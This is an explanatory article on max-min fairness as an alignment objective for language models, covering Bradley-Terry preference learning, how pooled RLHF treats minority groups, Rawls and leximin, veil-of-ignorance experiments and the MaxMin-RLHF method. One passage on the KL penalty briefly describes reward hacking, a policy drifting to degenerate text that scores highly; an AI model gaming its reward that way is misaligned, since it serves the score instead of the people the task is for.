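# Max-min fairness as an alignment objective: training a model for its least-satisfied group of people

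## How many people's preferences become one training objective

Max-min fairness means choosing, among options that affect several groups of people, the one under which the worst-served group does best. Researchers have applied this rule to language models, the systems behind chatbots, at the stage where a developer tunes a model on people's judgements of its answers. Those judgements conflict. Some people want long answers and others want short ones, and people disagree more deeply on moral and political questions. A developer who trains one model for everybody has to combine these preferences, and the usual method in effect averages them. Under the max-min objective, the developer instead trains the model to make the least-satisfied group as satisfied as possible, even where most people would have preferred a different model.

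The combining takes place inside reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard procedure for fitting a language model to human preferences.

### From choices to rewards

Nobody can fully define what makes an answer good. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it. Scoring answers directly does not work well either. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that an evaluator cannot give a paragraph a meaningful number but can reliably tell which of two paragraphs is better. RLHF therefore starts from pairwise choices.

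The developer first trains a general-purpose language model on a small set of good example answers. The result is called the reference policy, where a policy is a model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The reference policy then produces two responses to a prompt, and a human annotator marks the better one. Many annotators do this for many prompts, and their choices form the training data.

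To get from choices to scores, developers mostly use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and it makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 is preferred 95% of the time. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding ten points to every response's reward doesn't change the probabilities.

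The reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that estimates these hidden rewards. The developer adjusts its parameters to maximise the probability of the annotators' choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. This means minimising the sum of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$ over all the comparisons, where $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ is the rejected one. The fitted reward model can then score responses that no annotator has seen.

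In the last stage the reward model stands in for the annotators. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the responses that score well. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $D$ is the distribution of prompts. The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference policy. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a single prompt equals $\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. If the reference policy gives two responses 50%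 each and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the move costs 0.037 units of reward.

The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate, and a poor one for responses unlike those that people compared. Rawat explains that without the penalty, the policy drifts towards degenerate text that happens to score highly, a failure known as reward hacking. In this formula, a larger $\beta$ lets the policy change less, but other papers use $\beta$ differently. Halpern and colleagues scale the penalty by $1/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ allows more change. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses $\beta$ for how closely people's choices follow their rewards.

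Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that fits the policy directly to the comparisons. The reward is then implicit in the policy, and Rawat observes that the question of whose preferences count still applies.

### What pooling does to disagreement

This procedure does not record who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity "hidden context" because it affects the choice but is not an input to the reward model.

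For example, suppose a population has two groups, a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%, and the members of each group share one reward function. A single prompt has three possible responses. Response A is worth 1 to the majority and 0 to the minority, response B is worth 0 to the majority and 1 to the minority, and response C is worth 0.6 to both.

By the Bradley-Terry formula, a member of the majority prefers A to B with probability 0.73 and a member of the minority does so with probability 0.27. If the groups supply comparisons in proportion to their size, A wins $0.8 \times 0.73 + 0.2 \times 0.27$, or about 64%, of the pooled comparisons with B. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, state the general result. Let $\eta_u$ be the share of group $u$ in the feedback and $p_u$ the probability that its members prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. The standard loss is smallest when the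 fitted probability equals the share-weighted mixture

$$\bar p \;=\; \sum_u \eta_u\, p_u .$$

For a given pair of responses, the expected loss of a fitted probability $q$ is $-\bar p\log q-(1-\bar p)\log(1-q)$. This loss depends on the groups only through $\bar p$ and is smallest at $q=\bar p$.

So the 64% figure is the only information kept about the two groups. It would be the same if there were no disagreement and everyone mildly preferred A, with a reward gap of 0.57. The formula also weights each group by its share of the feedback, which may differ from its share of the population. A group that makes up 20% of users but supplies 5% of the comparisons gets a weight of 5%.

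A single reward model cannot reproduce even the mixture exactly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mixture of Bradley-Terry models is not in general a Bradley-Terry model. In the example, the pooled choices imply a reward gap of 0.20 between A and C and 0.39 between C and B, so the gap between A and B should be 0.59, but the pooled choices between A and B imply 0.57. No three scores fit all three gaps, so the fitted model is a compromise however much data the developer collects. The mismatch is small here only because the rewards are close together. Gölz and colleagues describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user, an imaginary person whose tastes best explain everybody's choices.

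Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the form of the reward, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda score, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. Pooled training thus averages people's choices, which is not quite the same as averaging their rewards. In the example with A, B and C, both averages rank A first, then C, then B. According to Shirali and colleagues, such agreement requires the average of the groups' choice probabilities to be close to the probability that their average reward gap would produce.

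In other cases, the response with the highest average reward can differ from the one that pooled choices favour. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users, perhaps 80%, come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The remaining users need the information badly. Average reward is higher if the chatbot mentions the grant, since the minority gains a lot and the majority loses little. The pooled choices favour leaving it out, because in this model a choice shows which response a person prefers but not how strongly.

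Bradley-Terry choices carry some information about the strength of preferences, since people pick a strongly preferred response more consistently, but pooled choices can still rank responses differently from their average values. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups judge summaries. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short each average 1.33, and medium averages 1. Yet medium wins about 50.3% of pooled comparisons against either rival, so pooled training ranks it first, even though only the third group likes it best, and only mildly.

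Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover even the ranking of responses by average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many it receives. They also find that the fitted ranking is correct when people's deviations from the average are independent of one another and follow the same distribution for every response. That condition fails when a topic matters much more to one group than to others. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference-learning methods, cites a related proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify annotators' hidden types, and that annotators would have to rank at least three responses at a time.

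Experiments with simulated annotators fit the theory. Chakraborty and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences, then trained one reward model on their combined choices and varied the ratio between the groups. With equal numbers, the reward model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. At two to one, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 49%. At ten to one, it was 42%, worse than guessing, compared with 72% for the larger group.

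In a smaller simulation, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*) found that a pooled model was right on 56% of choices for the best-served of three groups and 40 to 41% for the other two. They attribute the gap to majority dominance, but each group had 20 simulated raters, so group size cannot explain it. The model was also right on only 47% of choices overall, so the result is weak evidence for anything beyond that set-up.

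### The average objective and the max-min objective

Suppose now that the developer knows the groups and has fitted a separate reward model $r_u$ to the choices of each one. (Chakraborty and colleagues propose an algorithm for inferring the groups where nobody has labelled them.) Write

$$R_u(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]$$

for the reward that group $u$ can expect from policy $\pi$. One number per group remains, and the developer has to decide how to turn these numbers into a single quantity for training to maximise.

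The average objective, which Shirali and colleagues adopt, is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \sum_u \eta_u R_u(\pi)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The objective is to choose the policy that maximizes the population-weighted mean of the groups' rewards minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Here $\eta_u$ is group $u$'s share of the population, which the developer can set correctly even if the feedback over-represents some groups.

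The max-min objective of Chakraborty and colleagues is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \min_u R_u(\pi)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The max-min objective is to find the policy that maximizes the lowest group reward minus the same penalty. The penalty does not depend on the group, so subtracting it before or after taking the minimum gives the same result.

Both objectives multiply each group's reward by a non-negative weight $w_u$, and the weights sum to one. The average objective fixes each weight in advance at the group's share of the population. The max-min objective puts all the weight on whichever group is worst off under a given policy, regardless of that group's size. The weight can therefore move from one group to another as training changes the policy.

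For the three responses, the objectives compare the following numbers.

| Response | Reward to majority (80%) | Reward to minority (20%) | Weighted average | Lowest group reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Without the KL penalty ($\beta=0$), the average objective selects A and the max-min objective selects C. Moving from A to C raises the minority's reward from 0 to 0.6, but lowers the majority's from 1 to 0.6 and the population average from 0.8 to 0.6.

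A policy may also mix responses at random, but no mixture serves the worse-off group as well as C does. Choosing A half the time and B half the time gives each group an expected reward of 0.5. The two groups' rewards sum to 1 under A or B and to 1.2 under C, so no mixture can give both groups more than 0.6, and only C alone gives both 0.6.

The average objective selects A only if the majority exceeds 60% of the population, because A's average reward equals the majority's share while C's is always 0.6. With a split of 55 to 45, both objectives select C. The max-min objective selects C for any split, even if the minority is one person in a thousand. These comparisons assume that a reward of 0.6 means the same to both groups, which choices between pairs of responses do not establish by themselves.

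Defenders of the max-min objective appeal to a principle of justice that ranks arrangements by how well the worst-off people fare, while those who favor maximizing the average hold that each person's satisfaction should count equally. Prioritarians take a position in between, giving extra weight to gains for the worse-off but not absolute priority. Others would combine people's choices with an explicit voting rule, or train separate models for different groups instead of a single model.

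## The case for maximising the minimum: the fairness principle behind it

The max-min objective applies to language models a rule that economists and philosophers have long debated for whole societies. In social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, it is known as the egalitarian rule. Let $u_i(x)$ be a number for how well off person $i$ is under option $x$. The rule selects the option whose lowest such number is highest:

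$$\max_{x\in X}\;\min_{i}\;u_i(x).$$

The economist Amartya Sen analysed the rule in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). Chakraborty and colleagues replace options with policies and people with groups, and subtract the KL penalty. The best-known argument for giving priority to the worst-off comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who defended the difference principle in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Under this principle, social and economic inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

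### Priority, group size and equality

The comparisons below show which choices the rule requires. In each pair, the first number is the reward of the 80% majority and the second is the reward of the 20% minority.

| Option X | Option Y | Max-min selects | Leximin selects | The average selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.50) | (0.51, 0.51) | Y | Y | X |
| (0.50, 0.50) | (0.90, 0.60) | Y | Y | Y |
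| (0.60, 0.60) | (0.60, 0.90) | neither (a tie) | Y | Y |

In the top row, moving from X to Y gives the minority 0.01 more and the majority 0.39 less. Max-min still selects Y because it gives the worst-off group absolute priority. A gain to that group outweighs any loss to a better-off group, as long as the better-off group does not fall below the old minimum. As in the earlier example, group sizes make no difference.

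The middle row shows that maximising the minimum is different from maximising equality. The rule selects Y over X, although X is perfectly equal and Y is not, because Y's worst-off group has 0.60 instead of 0.50.

In the bottom row, both options have a lowest reward of 0.60, so max-min ranks them equally, although Y is better for the minority and no worse for the majority. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the lowest values first, then the second-lowest if those are equal, and so on up to the highest. Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, calls this procedure the "lexical difference principle" and cites Sen for it. He expected that real societies would never need it to break ties, because when a change would greatly benefit the better-off, there would surely be some way to pass part of the gain on to the worse-off.

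That expectation is less likely to hold for a language model. Suppose the majority cares how the model formats computer code and the minority does not. Better formatting then raises the majority's reward and leaves the minority's unchanged. If the minority is the worst-off group, the max-min objective gives the developer no reason to make the improvement, and the KL penalty gives a slight reason not to.

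The levelling-down objection applies here. Derek Parfit and other critics of egalitarianism argue that anyone who values equality for its own sake must see something good in making the better-off worse off, even when nobody gains. Going from (0.60, 0.90) to (0.60, 0.60) is an example. Max-min ranks the two outcomes equally, but leximin ranks (0.60, 0.60) lower because the second-lowest value falls while the lowest stays the same. The objection therefore does not apply to leximin, and it applies to max-min only when the minimums are tied. Rawls's reasoning does not support levelling down either, since the people who choose principles in his theory feel no envy and would not accept a loss merely so that others also have less.

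The rule ignores how many people each response satisfies partly because it treats groups as the units. Leximin applied to the two groups ranks the earlier responses A and B equally, since each gives 0 to one group and 1 to the other. Leximin applied to a hundred individuals selects A, because the twenty lowest values are 0 under both responses but the twenty-first is 1 under A and 0 under B. A developer who adopts the rule therefore has to decide whether its units are groups or people.

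### The axioms that lead to leximin

Absolute priority looks extreme when stated outright, but its defenders can also derive it from conditions that look milder. The central one is Hammond equity, which the economist Peter Hammond introduced in 1976. It applies to two options, X and Y, that differ for only two people, one of whom is worse off than the other under both. If the worse-off person does better under X and the better-off person does better under Y, then X is at least as good as Y.

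For example, suppose three groups have rewards of (0.2, 0.3, 0.6) under X and (0.1, 0.9, 0.6) under Y. The third group is unaffected. The first group is worse off than the second either way, and it prefers X. Hammond equity therefore ranks X at least as high as Y, even though choosing X gives the first group 0.1 more and the second group 0.6 less. This condition is much stronger than one that only approves transfers in which one group gains exactly what the other loses.

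Leximin is the only complete and consistent ranking that satisfies Hammond equity and two further conditions, Pareto and anonymity. Under the Pareto condition, an option is better if someone gains and nobody loses. Under anonymity, only the pattern of rewards matters, so swapping two people's positions changes nothing.

A short derivation shows how a condition about two people at a time leads to priority over any number of people. *Who are the least advantaged?* (Tungodden and Vallentyne, 2006) illustrates absolute priority with the options (1, 99, 99) and (2, 3, 4). The derivation starts from (1, 99, 99).

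1. Raise the first person to 1.5 and lower the second to 2.5. By Hammond equity, (1.5, 2.5, 99) is at least as good as the starting point.
2. Raise the first person to 1.9 and lower the third to 3. By Hammond equity again, (1.9, 2.5, 3) is at least as good as (1.5, 2.5, 99).
3. Everyone has more under (2, 3, 4) than under (1.9, 2.5, 3), so (2, 3, 4) is better by the Pareto condition.

It follows that (2, 3, 4) is better than (1, 99, 99), even though the first person gains only 1 and the other two together lose 191. With a thousand well-off people, the derivation takes a thousand steps of the same kind. Someone who finds the conclusion unacceptable has to reject Hammond equity, since the other conditions are hard to dispute. The natural objection to Hammond equity is that it ignores how much each side gains or loses.

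An advantage of ignoring amounts is that leximin's ranking stays the same when every group's rewards pass through the same increasing function, because it depends only on who is worse off than whom. A ranking by average reward can change. With a 55 to 45 split, response C, worth 0.6 to everybody, has a higher average than response A, 0.60 to 0.55. If every reward is squared, A has the higher average, 0.55 to 0.36, while leximin ranks C first in both cases. Using leximin still requires some way to tell which of two groups is worse off.

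### Rawls's argument

Rawls looked for principles that people would agree to if they had to settle the basic terms of their society from a fair starting point, which he called the original position. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that an imaginary agreement like this binds nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* replies that Rawls uses the agreement to work out what follows from convictions people already hold, for instance that nobody should be able to tailor the rules to his own case, rather than to create obligations.

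The starting point is fair because the parties choose behind a veil of ignorance. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, values or even attitude to risk. Someone who does not know whether he is rich cannot argue for low taxes out of self-interest. Since nothing distinguishes the parties, they all find the same arguments convincing, so one party's choice can stand for a unanimous agreement.

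Rawls also assumes that each party tries to advance his own aims as far as possible and takes no interest in how the others fare. Because the veil hides their particular aims, the parties reason in terms of primary goods, which are useful whatever a person's aims are: rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth.

The most disputed step is why such people would attend to the worst position. Harsanyi (1975) argues in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?* that a party behind a similar veil who maximised expected welfare would favour a utilitarian principle. According to the course notes in Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2021*, the core of Rawls's case is that the parties compare the worst possible life under each set of principles and choose the set whose worst life is best. People do not normally decide in this way, so Rawls points to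 three special features of the choice. The parties have no sound basis for estimating their chances of ending up in any given position. His principles guarantee them a minimum they can live with, so they care relatively little about getting more. Rival principles could also leave them in a position they could not accept. Rawls later gave the lack of probabilities only a minor role, in *Justice as Fairness* (2001).

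In the revised *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls denies that his argument for the difference principle assumes extreme attitudes to risk. He also avoids calling the principle "maximin", since that name belongs to a rule for choice under great uncertainty. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, does use the name, but sets out to give reasons for the principle that are completely independent of that rule.

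The independent case rests largely on reciprocity. Everyone's well-being depends on social cooperation, and nobody deserves their natural talents or the class they were born into. The fortunate may profit from their luck, but only on terms that also improve the position of the less fortunate, who could then cooperate willingly. A society that maximised total satisfaction could require some people to accept worse life prospects simply because others gained more. Rawls doubts that people who regard one another as equals would agree to that. He also thinks a conception of justice is better if people who live under it come to support it.

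Reciprocity explains why everybody should benefit from an inequality, but it is less clear why the worst-off should benefit as much as possible. Rawls observes that, starting from equality, there are indefinitely many ways to make everyone better off, and most of them do not maximise the lowest position. In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka (2025) argues that reciprocity can justify maximising the lowest position, but only in a more personal form than Rawls was willing to allow. In Otsuka's version, it matters whether particular individuals are better or worse off than they could have been. The max-min objective does not make this comparison, because it depends on each group's reward and not on what the group might have had under another policy.

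### From a just society to a language model

A developer who cites Rawls for the max-min objective is borrowing a principle he designed for the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution, economy and other main institutions. He excluded the allotment of particular goods to known people, and warned that intuitions about such allotments might be a poor guide to the basic structure, and vice versa. Whether a company's language model could belong to the basic structure depends on how one defines the term. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (2024) describes a dispute between philosophers who include only institutions with legal power to coerce, which would leave out private corporations, and others who judge by how profoundly an institution affects people's lives. On the second view, a model that many people depend on for schooling or official advice has a better claim to belong than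 a chatbot that recommends films, which neither view would include.

The two principles also use different measures of who is worst off. Rawls ranks positions by the primary goods that people can expect over a life, while the max-min objective ranks groups by how much they like a model's answers. A prosperous group that is hard to please could therefore count as worse off than a poor group that is content with mediocre answers. The two measures sometimes agree, but the objective does not ensure that they will. In the college-admissions example of Siththaranjan and colleagues, they agree because the students who are badly served by a chatbot that omits the Pell Grant are also the ones with less money.

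Rawls also ranks equal basic liberties first and fair equality of opportunity second. The difference principle applies only within those limits, so no economic gain to the poorest can justify taking away anyone's freedom of speech or conscience. The max-min objective has one number per group and no prior limits. If the least-satisfied group would be happier with a model that misled people about the group's political opponents, that would count as a gain like any other. A developer who wanted Rawls's ordering would have to impose such limits separately.

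The special features of the original position also do not carry over well. A developer can often estimate each group's share of users, and so the odds of belonging to it. For many prompts, the worst outcome is an answer in an unwelcome style, which people can tolerate. The argument from caution is stronger where a bad answer does lasting harm, as when a student misses out on financial aid. The argument from reciprocity carries over more easily, at least to people whose feedback helped build the model but whom it serves poorly. Even so, the difference principle is not a general rule for compensating disadvantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* describes it as a principle for economic institutions among people who contribute to cooperation, and as inadequate for deciding on care and compensation for serious disabilities.

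Tungodden and Vallentyne point out that by "worst-off" Rawls meant a least advantaged class, although most writers interpret his difference principle as leximin over individuals. One definition he suggested for this class was everyone with less than half the median income and wealth. The class as a whole has absolute priority over everybody else, but gains and losses within it can offset one another. Tungodden and Vallentyne give a version that gives priority to the total of people's benefits, counting each person's only up to a fixed level of 10. It ranks (1, 10, 10) above (2, 9, 9) because the totals are 21 and 20, even though the worst-off individual has less.

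They also prove that these trade-offs depend on how the line is set. The line may move with the distribution, for example when the least advantaged are everyone below the average. Under a few plausible conditions, including that the ranking has no cycles, the principle can then never count an option as more just if it gives the worst-off individual less. That brings it close to leximin again. Substantial trade-offs are possible again if the line depends on the lowest level, for example if the class includes everyone with less than twice what the poorest person has.

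The max-min objective resembles Rawls's intended version in that $R_u$ is a single expected reward for a whole group. But it treats all members of the group as having the same tastes, so it does not protect a person whose tastes differ from the group's, however badly the model serves them.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant behind the veil

Experiments can test whether real people would choose as Rawls predicted. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) ran five online studies on principles for an AI assistant, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. They recruited 2,508 participants and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

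Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees. The four fields ranged from sparse to dense, so some positions were much better than others, and an AI assistant could add to the harvest. The participant chose one of two principles for the assistant. One was "Collect as many trees as possible", which in practice meant helping the players with the densest fields. The other was to collect trees for the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. Participants expected a bonus that grew with their own harvest. People in the control condition learned which field they had before choosing, while people behind the veil learned it only afterwards. The other three players were computer-controlled bots, although in four of the studies participants believed the bots were human.

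| Study | What was distinctive | Participants analysed | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off, veil against control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version, described in text and charts | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Larger, preregistered repeat | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Preregistered, played as a real-time game | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew that the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
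| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 196 | No significant effect (p = 0.21) |

An odds ratio of 2.6 would raise the share of people making a choice from 50% to 72%. The two large studies, 2 and 3, give the most dependable estimates, and both are well below the first study's 9.3.

Weidinger and colleagues then tested whether people stood by their choices. After the harvest, each participant received a new position at random and chose again for a hypothetical further round. Among people in study 2 who had chosen to help the worst-off but were no longer favoured by that principle, 66% of those in the veil condition kept it, compared with 30% of the controls. Among those who had chosen the largest total harvest and now stood to lose by it, 29% in the veil condition and 33% of the controls kept it. In studies 4 and 5, the veil made no significant difference to whether people kept their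 choices.

Weidinger and colleagues attribute the effect more to thoughts of fairness than to caution. In study 1, mentions of fairness or equality in people's explanations accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, on a standard measure of fit, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and 2.5% or less for political orientation. This comparison probably overstates the role of fairness, because participants explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally describe the choice as fair. Study 4 also fits the fairness account poorly, since people behind the veil still favoured the worst-off when they knew the beneficiaries were bots.

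The results support giving some priority to the worst-off, but not max-min in particular. Participants could choose between only two principles, and neither was a compromise. In earlier experiments, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey offered more options and found support for hybrid principles that guarantee a minimum and otherwise aim for a high total. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such hybrids for AI. In their real-time game, the assistant that followed the "disadvantaged" principle mainly helped the two poorer positions, not just the poorest. Each position also held one person, so nobody had to choose between a small group and a large one, which is where max-min differs most sharply from maximising the average. Trees are also easier to count and compare than satisfaction with a chatbot's answers.

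The wording may also have mattered. When plain labels replaced the descriptions in study 5, the effect on choices was no longer significant, though the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect. By contrast, Huang, Greene and Bazerman reported in 2019 that reasoning behind a veil led people to favour the greater good. The veil seems to make people more impartial, and what impartial people choose may depend on the options they are given.

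All the participants lived in the United Kingdom and came from one recruitment website. In Nautilus, members of the team called the work a proof of concept. They told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), that they would like to see whether the results hold in other regions and for other uses of AI. No direct replication with new human participants appears to have followed.

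## MaxMin-RLHF: the objective, the algorithm and its experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues brought the max-min rule into preference training with MaxMin-RLHF, a method they published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. They argue that a single reward model fitted to everybody's choices must fail some groups. Their method learns one reward model per group and repeatedly improves the policy for whichever group is worst off. They test it on two language models.

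### A minimum over averages

Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate the objective with a robot that delivers goods to two groups on a small grid. The robot earns a reward from a group only by reaching it. If it never visits one group, the lowest group reward is zero, however large the reward from the other group. Maximising the minimum therefore makes the robot visit both.

In the language-model objective, each group's reward $R_u(\pi)$ is an average over all prompts and the policy's possible responses. The minimum is taken after this averaging, so a group can do badly on many prompts if high rewards on others make up for it. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, and a policy gives two groups rewards of (1, 0) on the first and (0, 1) on the second. The minimum is 0.5 because both groups average 0.5, although one group gets nothing on each prompt. A policy that gives both groups 0.45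 on both prompts scores lower on this objective, because its minimum is 0.45.

A stricter objective would take the minimum on each prompt and then average the results. That quantity can never be larger than the one in MaxMin-RLHF:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_u \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r_u(x,y)\Big]\;\le\;\min_u\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r_u(x,y).$$

In the example, the stricter objective gives the first policy 0 and the second 0.45, so it selects the second.

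Averaging rewards over prompts before taking the minimum across groups lets each group win on the prompts that matter most to it, which can leave every group better off. Suppose one policy gives two groups rewards of (1, 0.4) on the first prompt and (0.4, 1) on the second, while a compromise policy gives (0.5, 0.5) on both. Both groups average 0.7 under the first policy and 0.5 under the compromise, so averaging first selects the first policy. The per-prompt objective selects the compromise, because its worst reward on each prompt is 0.5 instead of 0.4.

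Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, for agents that make long sequences of decisions. They say that fair treatment requires applying the fairness measure to each party's expected total, and that averaging a fairness score over separate runs does not guarantee it. For example, if a bus serves one district on Monday and another on Tuesday, the minimum level of service is zero on each day, but both districts are served over the two days.

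This reasoning is weaker for a chatbot, because the members of a group do not share its answers. A low-income student who gets a poor reply about college aid gains nothing when another low-income student gets a good recipe. The average for low-income students may be high even if those who ask about money get poor answers. The objective also averages every group's reward over one common distribution of prompts, so if a minority asks unusual questions, most of its score comes from questions that other people ask.

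### What the impossibility theorem proves

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate their method with what they call an impossibility result. It concerns $\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$, the policy that comes from fitting one reward model to the pooled choices and then training on it. They compare this policy with $\pi_u^*$, the policy that the same training would produce from group $u$'s own reward function. The difference is the alignment gap:

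$$\text{gap}_u = F_u(\pi_u^*)-F_u(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}), \qquad F_u(\pi)=R_u(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

This is the group's regret, or how far its reward falls short of what a policy trained for that group alone would give, with the KL penalty subtracted from both rewards.

The theorem sets a lower limit on the gap in terms of how much the groups disagree. Chakraborty and colleagues measure disagreement by the total variation distance, written TV. For one pair of responses, it is simply the difference between two groups' probabilities of preferring the first. In the opening example, the two groups prefer A to B with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, so the distance is 0.46. In its original form, the theorem is

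$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_\psi L_\pi}{16\,\beta^2 D^2}\,\sum_k \eta_k\,\mathrm{TV}(p_u,p_k).$$

The symbols $D$ and $\lambda_\psi$ describe the numerical features from which the reward model computes its scores, and $L_\pi$ depends on the smallest probability that the policies give to any response.

The sum weights group $u$'s distance from each other group by that group's share. In the example, it is $0.8\times 0.46$, or 0.37, for the minority and $0.2\times 0.46$, or 0.09, for the majority, so the guaranteed gap is four times as large for the minority. The gap also grows as $\beta$ falls, because a smaller penalty lets the policy move further towards the pooled reward.

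Pooled training fits a mixture of the groups' choice probabilities, and this mixture generally differs from group $u$'s own probabilities. Bradley-Terry probabilities change only gradually with the rewards, so a given difference in probabilities implies at least a certain difference in rewards. Different rewards lead to different policies, and every policy other than $\pi_u^*$ has a lower value of $F_u$.

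Lemma 1, which covers the step from choices to rewards, contained an error in the first version. Its proof treats group $u$'s distance from the pooled mixture as equal to the weighted sum of its distances from the other groups. This is correct for two groups, but with three or more the differences can cancel. Suppose three equally large groups prefer one response to another with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The pooled probability is 50%, so the pooled model fits the middle group perfectly for this pair, whereas the original lemma implies a mismatch.

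Chakraborty and colleagues corrected the lemma after receiving a report of the error. The revised bound is proportional to $\varepsilon(1-\eta_u)$, where

$$\varepsilon=\mathrm{TV}(p_u,p_i)-\max_{k\ne u}\mathrm{TV}(p_k,p_i)$$

must be positive for some group $i$. In words, group $u$ must be further from group $i$ than any other group is. The middle group in the example does not meet this condition, but the two outer groups do. The corrected result therefore shows that pooling fails groups with extreme preferences. A moderate group may do well under it.

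The proof of the theorem has further problems. The appendix shows that the gap is at least proportional to the *square* of the mismatch in rewards, but the final bound uses the lemma's measure of disagreement without squaring it. With two groups in an 80 to 20 split, squaring would make the minority's bound sixteen times the majority's instead of four times. The constant $L_\pi$ is in the denominator in the appendix but in the numerator in the theorem. As printed, the bound grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, which cannot be right because a group's loss in that limit cannot exceed the difference between its best and worst rewards.

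An exact formula for the gap avoids these problems. Under the KL penalty, the best policy for group $u$ multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by $e^{r_u(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Substituting this policy into $F_u$ gives

$$\text{gap}_u=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}\,\Vert\,\pi_u^*).$$

With only responses A and B, and a reference policy that gives each 50%, the minority's gap is 0.15 at $\beta=2$, 0.54 at $\beta=0.5$ and 0.99 at $\beta=0.1$. It approaches 1, the most the minority could lose, while the majority's gap stays at or below 0.03. These results still support the qualitative conclusion that pooling hurts the minority far more than the majority, and that a weaker penalty increases the harm up to a limit.

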